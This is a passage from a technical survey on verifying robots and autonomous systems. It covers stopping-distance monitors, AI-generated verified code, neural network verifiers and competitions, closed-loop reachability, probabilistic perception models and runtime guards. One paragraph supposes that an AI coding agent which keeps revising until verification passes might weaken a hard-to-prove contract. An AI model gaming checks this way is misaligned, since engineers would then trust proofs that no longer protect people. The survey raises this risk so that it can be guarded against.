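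The team still has to connect the monitor to something that can stop the robot. The requirement above also has a fault that none of these tools would detect. Its figure of 4.25 metres is right only at 2 metres per second. The robot needs 1.75 metres at 1 metre per second and 7.75 metres at 3 metres per second, so the monitor would raise false alarms at lower speeds and miss real dangers at higher ones.

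| | VeriPhy | HAMR | FRET, Ogma and Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A model of the robot's motion | An architecture with contracts | A requirement in restricted English |
| Stopping rule | Engineers propose it and a proof confirms it | Engineers write it into a contract | Engineers write it into the requirement |
| Result | Machine code that can override a controller | Code with contracts, tests and monitors | C code that reports violations |
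| Main remaining risk | The sensors and the equations of motion | Wrong contracts and unverified components | A wrong requirement, or no response to the alarm |

The routes could work together. VeriPhy's proof could supply the formula for a GUMBO contract, and seL4 could provide the separation in memory that VeriPhy assumes. (RoboStar, which a later section describes, generates code from models designed for robots.)

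### Code and proofs written by AI

Writing proofs used to be the most laborious part of carrying a guarantee from design to code. Language models can now write a program together with its proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the result. A model that makes mistakes can still be useful because it can try again when the checker rejects a proof.

How often AI models succeed at writing verified programs depends on the proof language. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave general-purpose models formal specifications and asked for verified programs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, a proof assistant. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures do not measure the effect of language alone. However, Dafny's verifier finds much of a proof automatically, while Lean requires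 more of the steps to be written out. Current models are considerably stronger than the 2025 models tested.

Researchers have since turned to larger and harder problems. *KVerus* (2026) generates proofs for Rust code, and *TLA-Verus* (2026) uses AI agents to work on temporal properties. These properties matter for robots because they include requirements such as "the robot eventually reaches the charger."

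In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) applied AI to the HAMR tools. Their test case was the control system of an infant incubator, with requirements spread over 37 pages of text, tables and figures. They first gave the documents to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. After 33 minutes and about 19 million input tokens, it had not completed a single block of GUMBO.

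The team then added written rules for the translation. One rule turns "if X, then the output shall be Y" into a contract that assumes X and guarantees Y. Another adds a stored variable when the English requires memory, as in "shall not be changed". The agent now produced more than 40 contracts. In a second experiment, it repaired about 17 type errors in the application code, and the code passed every formal check in under 20 minutes.

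This shows that AI can complete the whole route from English to verified code, but only for one well-known example. It is weaker evidence that the rules caused the improvement, because the first run used GPT-5.1 and the later one used GPT-5.2, and the newer model may explain some of the gain. The team also started developing its rules from the incubator's model contract, so the test does not show how well the rules would work on another system.

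Beg and colleagues had three language models add specifications to C programs in a single attempt. Between 83 and 95 per cent of the programs passed verification, depending on the model. Those programs met their specifications, but the specifications may not have been useful. If a program wrongly brakes at 4 metres and a model reads it and writes the specification "brakes at 4 metres", the proof succeeds and the error remains.

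Some large projects automate verification by conventional means. Volunteers and companies are verifying Rust's standard library using proof harnesses, which are small programs that specify what a verifier should check. They wrote 725 harnesses by hand in the first year, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes a tool that then generated 16,748 harnesses, of which 11,970 (71 per cent) passed. The project also needs several verifiers, because bounded model checking works well on simple code but not on complicated structures in memory.

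The library is easier to specify than a robot because its main property, that a function never triggers certain kinds of undefined behaviour, comes from the language definition and is the same for thousands of functions. A tool can therefore fill it in automatically. A tool can't get a robot's stopping distance this way, because the language definition doesn't include it.

### Why cheaper proof is not enough

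As proof takes less effort, the specification and the model of the environment account for a larger share of the work and risk. Of the 29 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, 11 considered verification feasible only with well-defined requirements, or of limited use without them. Twelve described finding bugs in code or specifications as a success. If people no longer work through proofs themselves, they may miss some of the specification faults that doing so used to expose.

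When the same AI writes the contract and the code, it can make the same mistake in both, and the code will still pass verification. For example, it might fail to account for the robot accelerating before its next decision, and write a contract that requires braking at 2 metres and code that meets it. An agent that keeps revising until verification passes could also weaken a contract that is hard to prove. Engineers can guard against these problems by approving the contract first and preventing the agent from changing it.

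KeYmaera X can also check the contract against a model of the physics. It would reject the 2-metre rule, because the robot in the model would hit the wall. However, this check depends on the model's assumption that the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and no proof tool can establish whether that figure is right.

That takes measurements on real floors of the kinds where the robot will work. By the approximation given earlier (3 divided by the failure rate), a team that wants 95 per cent confidence that braking falls short in fewer than 1 in 1,000 stops needs to measure about 3,000 stops and find none where it falls short.

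## What can be proved about a neural network on its own?

The stopping rule in the previous section is a short formula that an engineer can read and justify. A neural network's behaviour instead comes from thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, adjusted during training, and an engineer can rarely say what any one of them is for. Verification tools therefore treat the whole network as one long calculation and work out what outputs it can produce.

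### Stating a property

The calculation runs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. Most network verifiers are designed for the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A property of a network consists of an input region and an output condition, much like the assumption and guarantee in a contract. The property holds if every input in the region gives an output that meets the condition.

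The most studied property is local robustness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define it for a network that assigns each input to the class with the highest score. Suppose the network assigns an image p to class c. For images, a common version is:

for every image x: if |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then score_c(x) ≥ score_k(x) for every class k

If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, each pixel may change by at most one step on the usual 256-level scale. The property is local because it covers only images this close to one original. A team can repeat the proof for thousands of test images and report how often it succeeds, but this guarantees nothing about the next image from the camera.

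Networks with a few meaningful inputs allow more useful properties. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps pilotless aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes in five numbers that describe the aircraft and any intruder, and gives a score to each of five pieces of advice. The advice with the lowest score wins. One property is that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away:

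for every input: if distance ≥ D, then score(clear) ≤ score(a) for every other advisory a

Another property is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. These properties describe what the network should do, whereas local robustness only requires that its answer not change.

### A proof by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU units and one output:

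h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

The task is to prove that y is never more than 1.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds layer by layer. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same bounds hold for h₂, so y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds on y are correct but too loose to prove the property.

The bound is loose because it treats the two units as unrelated. In fact h₁ can reach 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and then h₂ is 0. Splitting the problem into two cases brings this out:

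- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₂ − x₁ is at most 0, so h₂ = 0 and y = h₁ ≤ 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≤ 1.

Every input falls into one of the cases, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds. This method is called branch and bound. A verifier computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too weak, and repeats until it has proved every case or found an input that breaks the property.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

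y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

without any cases, because the inputs cancel. This method, linear bound propagation, keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs, while intervals lose that information.

Linear bounds are not always enough either. If a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), is added to the output, the true maximum is still 1, but the linear bound for h₃ is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which raises the total bound to 2. Splitting on whether x₁ ≥ x₂ lowers the bound to 1.5 in both cases, just enough for the proof. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1 instead leaves one case with a bound of 2, which the tool would have to split again. Poor choices at each step can create thousands of extra cases, so much of the research is about how to choose splits.

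### Handing the problem to a solver

A verifier can also turn the network into equations and inequalities for a general solver. Mixed-integer linear programming gives each ReLU unit a switch d, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. For an input z between −1 and 1, the unit becomes

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ d, h ≤ z + 1 − d

These inequalities force h to equal z when d = 1 and 0 when d = 0. The solver then maximizes y. If d may also take fractional values, adding the last two inequalities gives h ≤ (z + 1)/2, which is the linear bound again. The two approaches are therefore closely related, and many tools use both.

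A third approach, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), combines logical case analysis with arithmetic to search for an input that breaks the property. Checking every combination of active and inactive units in an ACAS Xu network would mean 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases. Katz and colleagues' algorithm avoids most of them by starting with values that may violate some of the ReLU equations, fixing the violations one at a time, and only occasionally treating a unit's active and inactive cases separately. Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

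A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Computing bounds without splitting is sound but incomplete. In principle, splitting until every unit is fixed as active or inactive makes the method complete for ReLU networks, but in practice the verifier may run out of time.

### What the 2026 competition measured

Researchers compare network verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 benchmarks in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) covers eight teams and 16 main benchmarks.

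The 2026 benchmarks contained 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 (92 per cent). Two people made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. PyRAT settled 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

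| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classification (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

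For ACAS Xu, three tools settled every instance within the 116-second limit. Some of these checks had originally taken days or never finished. The properties held in 139 instances and failed in 47, and each failure came with a counterexample that engineers can inspect.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The winner did much worse on the transformers than on VGGNet-16, which has about 2,000 times as many parameters. Transformers contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and the people who proposed the transformer benchmark had removed the easy instances. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow only one pixel to change.

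The size of the input region matters too. The MetaRoom networks recognise objects from a moving camera, as a rover must, but the permitted movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. On three networks for recognising traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved any property.

### Compared with the networks on real robots

The benchmark networks for control are close to realistic sizes. ACAS Xu was a prototype for use on aircraft, and a network that turns a few measurements into a steering command can be small.

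Verification is less advanced for perception networks. The competition's object detector is a version of YOLOv2, but its proposers replaced the main part with a much smaller network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a full high-definition frame has about 770 times as many pixels. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers. Networks in use often have millions or billions of parameters, as Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) note in *Vehicle*, a paper about linking network proofs to the rest of a system. Even so, some robot perception can be verified. Researchers verified the networks that label parts of a sonar image for the underwater pipe-inspection vehicle mentioned earlier, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*.

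Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one network for classifying small colour photographs labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0 per cent, for pixel changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design labelled 57.2 per cent correctly and was provably robust on 35.5 per cent. A driverless car could not rely on a classifier that is wrong more than four times in ten, however many of its answers are provably robust.

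### Pixels are not pedestrians

If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a proof of local robustness guarantees that the network will keep making the mistake when the pixels change slightly. The proof also doesn't cover most of the changes that happen on a street. If the pedestrian turns round or it starts to rain, many pixels change by far more than 1/255, so the new image is outside the input region.

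Some researchers make the region more meaningful by connecting two networks. In one competition benchmark, a generator network draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The second network uses this image to estimate the distance. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 instances, found counterexamples for 12, and left one unresolved.

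This turns a property stated in pixels into one stated in metres, but it holds only for images the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce fog, the proof does not cover fog. Someone also has to test whether the generated images match those from a real camera.

Seshia and colleagues prefer to specify the whole vehicle, but they say a "likely" specification, which a tool infers from examples of behaviour, may be good enough for testing the component.

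### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their answers are wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition received penalties, ranging from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate. Agate was a new tool with a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The penalties cover missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so the counts overstate how often a tool would approve a faulty network.

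False proofs are the more dangerous error, and they are hard to detect. A counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, but no single run can confirm that a property holds for every input. The organisers therefore include problems with known answers. One benchmark consists of logical puzzles converted into networks, and another, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. The winning tool's only penalty came on SoundnessBench, which the tool's developers had proposed.

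Without such checks, a high score can be hard to interpret. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may have been better at this task, but the benchmark was unlikely to expose false proofs because its proposers had removed instances with known counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere.

A better safeguard is for the verifier to produce a proof certificate that a small separate program can check. For the two-unit network above, the certificate could list the two linear bounds and state that adding them gives y ≤ 1. Certificates would be especially useful for a verifier like Vibecheck, which an AI wrote. Vibecheck received no penalties, but that is only evidence from testing. Certificates grow with the number of cases, since each case needs its own proof. Several research groups have built verifiers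 that produce them, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

### The network that actually runs

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network on the robot. Verifiers usually reason about real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

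whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1. The order of addition matters as well. Computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may choose different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. To show how large the effect can be, Szász and colleagues added units to a network that recognises handwritten digits. These units perform sums like the one above and change the network's answers when the result is unexpected. One version was right on 98.11 per cent of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Another version's accuracy rose from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent on the same graphics processor when the batch size changed from one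 image to ten.

They then tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups. All ten detected the network sensitive to batch size, but none reliably detected the one sensitive to precision or the one that depended on a rare order of addition. The faulty behavior of that last network never appeared in the eight environments they tried, although it could in principle.

These networks were deliberately sabotaged. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are normally tiny and matter mainly when a property only just holds. A team that trains its own network can leave a margin, for example by proving y ≤ 1.49 when it needs y ≤ 1.5, provided it can show that the rounding error stays below 0.01. Such a margin would not protect a team that buys a network from someone it does not trust. Szász and colleagues suggest verifying the network for one exact precision and order of operations, which the robot must then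 use. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where designers can bound the rounding error.

Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the rules by a small margin, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. In 2026 they began to require that a counterexample's input lie exactly inside the region. A counterexample whose output misses the condition by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof.

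### From metres to normalised numbers

A proof can also fail to match the system because the two use different units. Networks learn best when their inputs are on a small common scale, so programs usually convert physical measurements before passing them in. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues give the example of a car in a crosswind on a straight road 6 metres wide. Its network receives the current and previous sensor readings, s and r, in metres from the centre of the road, and outputs a change y in the car's sideways velocity. The engineers need this property:

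if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25, then |y + 2s − r| < 1.25

But the network does not take metres. It takes u = (s + 4)/8 and v = (r + 4)/8, which turn the range from −4 to 4 metres into 0 to 1. In those terms the property becomes

if u and v are between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 2.75 < y + 16u − 8v < 5.25

An expert on cars could check the first version but would struggle with the second. Even rounding its limits to 0.1 and 0.9 would leave the outer 5 centimetres on each side unproved. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two versions. Engineers would normally write the property three times, for the training software, the verifier and the proof assistant, and judge for themselves whether the three agree.

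Vehicle is a language for writing the property once, in metres, together with the conversion formula. Its compiler produces three things from that text. The first is a training penalty that grows the further the network is from satisfying the property. Training with this penalty makes the property more likely to hold but does not guarantee it. The second is a pair of queries for the network verifier Marabou, which searches for an input that makes y + 2s − r too high and for one that makes it too low. If Marabou shows that neither exists, the property is proved. If it finds one, Vehicle converts that input back into metres.

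The third is a statement of the property for a proof assistant, where engineers prove that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road. The arithmetic shows where the limits come from. The car's next distance from the centre is at most the sum of three things: the network's deviation (under 1.25 metres), the shift in the wind (up to 1) and the sensor errors (up to 0.75 in total). That comes to less than 3 metres, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, and the property applies again. (The next section looks at controllers whose effects build up over time.)

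Daggitt and colleagues report that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred units. Vehicle keeps the network's weights out of the proof assistant and records a fingerprint of the network file instead, so if someone retrains the network, the old result no longer counts.

The first version worked only with the proof assistant Agda. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) added support for Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra and proved the car safe in all four. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions lack the fingerprint check, so engineers using them must check for themselves that they install the verified network.

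Vehicle narrows the embedding gap but enlarges the trusted base, which now includes its compiler as well as Marabou. The developers have machine-checked proofs that the translations for training and verification are correct. They have a written proof for the export to proof assistants, which assumes that parts of the compiler work properly. Vehicle also reasons about real numbers, so the floating-point problem remains.

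Marabou accepts only linear conditions, so it can handle the car's property but not the stopping rule from the previous section, which contains the square of the speed. Vehicle would reject that rule and identify the part that is not linear. Vehicle is also of little use for cameras, because nobody can write the first version of the property the way the car's engineers could.

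## How does a neural network's analysis count towards the whole system?

A proof about a neural network on its own covers one calculation, from one input to one output. A robot repeats that calculation many times a second, and each output affects where the robot goes and therefore the network's next input. To make a claim about the robot, engineers have to analyse the closed loop of controller, machine and surroundings.

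### Why accuracy does not carry over

Suppose a rover's obstacle detector is right on 99.9 per cent of frames and processes 10 frames a second. If its errors are independent, it gets through a minute without an error only about 55 per cent of the time (0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55).

Most single errors do no harm, because the next frame corrects them. If the rover hits something only after five misses in a row, the chance of such a run starting at any given frame is at most 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. At 10 frames a second, that is about once in three million years of driving.

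This figure depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the detector still misses one frame in 1,000, but the misses come in bursts of ten because low sun blinds the camera for a second at a time. A burst then occurs every 10,000 frames on average, or about every 17 minutes, and every burst contains five misses in a row. The chance of an error-free minute rises to about 94 per cent, so by that measure the detector has improved.

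Real errors do cluster. TaxiNet is a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided TaxiNet's test images by lighting. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. Because an aircraft taxiing at night gets many dark images in a row, the network's errors are likely to occur close together.

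Accuracy also varies with position. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) sorted 11,108 images into five positions across the taxiway. TaxiNet identified the position correctly in 84 per cent of images from the centre, but in only 25 per cent from the far left and 36 per cent from the far right. The researchers attribute the difference to training that mostly followed the centre line. An error near the centre can therefore take the aircraft to a position where further errors are more likely.

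Some errors, however, make no difference. The controller responds in the same way to "left" and "far left", so it does not matter that the network mistakes "far left" for "left" in 36 per cent of the images from the far left. A single accuracy figure counts these mistakes along with the ones that send an aircraft onto the grass.

### Closed-loop reachability

If the network is a small controller, engineers can include it in a reachability analysis. The analysis starts with a set of possible states and bounds the commands the network could output in any of them. It then computes the states the machine could be in when the network next acts, and repeats the process from those states.

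Overestimates build up over successive steps. Suppose a network moves a rover halfway back to a line at each step, so a rover x metres from the line receives the command −0.5x. If the rover starts within 1 metre of the line, it is within 0.5 metres after one step. A tool that ignores the link between position and command has to allow for a rover at +1 receiving the command +0.5, so its set of possible positions grows to 1.5 metres on either side. After ten steps the set extends 58 metres each way, while the real rover is within a millimetre of the line. Practical tools therefore track how the command depends on the state, or divide the starting set into smaller pieces.

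Researchers compare these tools every year in a category of the ARCH-COMP competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results, from four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove selected properties.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead slows (5 s) | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
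| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches a goal (6 s), ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| The same task, training for robustness | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor climbs to a set height and stays there (5 s) | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking (40 s) | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The networks in the second and third rows have the same size and task, but CORA verified the one trained for robustness about 180 times faster. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 boxes, while JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

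A proof about the loop also depends on the rest of the system. In one benchmark, networks advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot chooses how sharply to follow the advice. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved that it stays clear if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same networks, they found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst. The result can also depend on when the controller acts. Three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into the required range when it acts every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, treats the controller as acting continuously and found that the pendulum arrives too late.

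The set of solved benchmark problems hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. No tool has solved the docking problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to a speed limit that varies nonlinearly with distance. JuliaReach could prove the 40-second docking property only after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. The longest run that any tool verified for a benchmark's full range of starting states lasted 20 seconds. None of the networks has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers.

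A more basic limitation for robots with cameras is that these controllers receive measurements such as position and speed, not images. Engineers can allow for perception errors by widening the set, for example by adding 0.2 metres on each side if the position estimate is never off by more than 0.2 metres. But someone then has to show that the perception network's error stays within that bound.

### Replacing perception with its error rates

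Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates, so they didn't have to analyse either. Their data included 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet classified 4,748 of them as "straight", 2,139 as "left" and 148 as "right". Their model therefore assigns these results probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021 when the aircraft is pointing straight. They added simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and used PRISM, the probabilistic model checker from the table-leg study, to calculate how often the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far.

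The size of such a model doesn't depend on the size of the network. PRISM could analyse 30 steps in under a tenth of a second, although TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes images of 360 by 200 pixels.

The model also shows which errors matter. If the aircraft is at the far right of the taxiway and pointing further right, multiplying the published probabilities gives about a 20 per cent chance that it leaves the taxiway or turns too far at the next step. In the mirror image on the left, the chance is about 1.6 per cent, because TaxiNet recognises a left heading 96 per cent of the time and a right heading only 52 per cent of the time. The developers can use this to decide which images to collect next.

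The error rates are estimates, and accounting for their uncertainty makes the analysis much harder. When Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to compute confidence intervals for the final probabilities, the analysis could not get beyond four steps in two hours. They also assumed that the test images were independent samples from the conditions the aircraft would meet, and that those conditions would not change.

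Watson and colleagues relaxed the last assumption by making separate tables for bright and dark conditions. They calculated the chance that an aircraft would stray too far from the centre line over 40 steps, if it had at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the line and pointing straight.

| Lighting in steps 1–20 and 21–40 | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
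| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Both kinds of image pooled in one table | 30.7% |

The pooled figure describes an aircraft that encounters day or night at random at each step. It is ten times too pessimistic for a bright day and much too optimistic for a dark night. A team that used the pooled table would also miss that the system works quite well if the aircraft taxis only in good light.

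The same method revealed a simulated racing car's weakness in left turns. The car's worst-case chance of failure was 33.8 per cent over four left turns, compared with 6.9 per cent over four right turns.

When nobody knows the order of conditions in advance, Watson and colleagues use a rule that covers every order. Suppose each stretch of driving fails with probability at most ε if it begins within an agreed range of conditions, and otherwise ends within that range. Then k stretches, in any order, fail with probability at most

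1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

so ten stretches with a 1 per cent risk each have a total risk of at most 9.6 per cent. The rule covers only the conditions that someone has listed and collected images for. If nobody made a table for fog, the result does not apply in fog.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) deals with uncertain error rates by giving each one a range. For example, if a network makes a certain mistake in 20 images out of 200, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 6 to 15 per cent. The model checker then assumes the worst values in these ranges. The resulting guarantee is nested. There is a stated confidence that the ranges contain the true rates and, if they do, the robot succeeds with at least a stated probability.

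Such guarantees can be very cautious. In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. The agent succeeded in every run in familiar conditions, but the method guaranteed only a 58 per cent chance of success. The guarantee also depends on how finely engineers divide the space. Reducing the grid cells from 1 unit across to 0.75 raised it from 3.6 to 69.5 per cent, with no change to the agent. In a second test, a car had to climb a hill while a network estimated its position from images. The method guaranteed a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but the starting points reported were close to the goal, with the car already near its top speed.

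### Contracts that mix proof and testing

A robot with several sensors may need its neural network only some of the time. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes advantage of this. Engineers divide the system into components with contracts, as in the calculus described earlier, but each contract also has a probability of holding. Engineers can support a contract with a proof in Lean, tests in simulation, or an assumption, such as a manufacturer's guarantee.

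When the system needs two contracts to hold, the tool adds their chances of failure. If one holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent and the other with at least 97 per cent, both hold with a probability of at least 96 per cent. This is true even if the components don't fail independently. The tool also multiplies the confidence levels, assuming the pieces of evidence are independent, so two results at 99.9 per cent confidence give a combined result at about 99.8 per cent.

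Another rule divides up the conditions the robot operates in, rather than the robot itself. In the first case study, a car has to brake automatically when it gets too close to the car ahead. It has a radar that is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, a laser that is accurate in clear air, and a camera with no guarantee. The car uses the median of the three distances. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within some limit, so is the median, whatever the camera reports. The team proved this, so they did not need to test perception when the car ahead was wide enough and the air was clear. These conditions made up 35 per cent of the simulated scenes, and the team spent all the testing time on the rest.

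After eight hours of simulation, the tool guaranteed that the car kept its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 per cent. Testing the whole system for the same time gave 91.55 per cent, both at 99.8 per cent confidence. The second case study was a drone flying along a wall in the wind, where proofs and assumed guarantees covered 53 per cent of the scenes. The guarantee rose from 99.61 to 99.81 per cent, which halves the possible failure rate. Lean checked the proofs for both case studies. Writing the car's proofs by hand took significant time, but an AI coding tool wrote the drone's in minutes.

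These gains come largely from assumptions. The team assumed the sensor guarantees were certain and did not test any real sensor. They also assumed that full braking would slow the car as required with a probability of at least 99 per cent, so the result for the whole car could never exceed 99 per cent.

The simulation also models the car's camera without a neural network, by adding a little random noise to the true distance. This matters most when a narrow vehicle is ahead in the rain, because the radar may then read too far and the laser too near, so the camera's reading is usually the median. The tests in those conditions show that the car brakes correctly if the camera is accurate, but a real network might also fail in the rain. Vin and colleagues leave the reality gap and a larger industrial study to future work.

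The result also depends on the mix of scenes. Suppose tests show that the car succeeds in at least 93 per cent of the unproved scenes. If proof covers 35 per cent of all scenes, the lower bound for all scenes is 95.5 per cent (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.93). In a rainy country where proof covers only 10 per cent, it is 93.7 per cent.

### Guarding an unproved network

Engineers can also limit what the network can do without verifying the network itself. A shield checks each command and replaces any that would break a safety rule. The Simplex architecture instead adds a second, simpler controller that engineers can verify. A switch keeps the complex controller in charge while the simple one could still recover, and transfers control before recovery becomes impossible. In the stopping example, where a robot approaches a wall, the simple controller brakes and the switch applies the distance rule. VeriPhy's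 checks, described earlier, work in much the same way. Vin and colleagues consider these guards complementary to their own method, and their braking car includes one. They proved that it always overrides the throttle when the measured distance is too short.

*Safe-ROS* puts the guard in a separate subsystem. Its example is an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear site. Ordinary ROS software plans the route and drives, while a small agent written in Gwendolen monitors the laser scanner and applies one rule: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately. The developers checked the agent's decisions with AJPF and its connection to the rest of the robot with Dafny. The proof about the agent does not depend on the planner, so the planner can be arbitrarily complicated.

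That proof does not guarantee that the robot will stop in time, which also depends on its speed and brakes. If the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared and the agent takes a tenth of a second to react, 5 centimetres is enough only at speeds below about 0.23 metres per second. The rule also applies only to obstacles that the robot detects. The developers say that their method does not verify sensor processing, the ROS messaging layer or the safety of the robot as a whole.

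The guard and the planner also share a weakness, because both rely on a single program to turn the scanner's three-dimensional measurements into a flat scan. If the program drops an overhanging pipe, the planner may drive towards it and the guard will not intervene. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this kind of common cause with a separate probability, which a second sensor for the guard would reduce here.

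A guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. A rover can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a car that brakes without reason on a motorway may cause an accident. A guard can also enforce only rules that it can check without the network. It can keep an inspection rover away from walls, but if the network misses a crack in a waste container, the guard has no better source of information.

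### Do test data resemble deployment?

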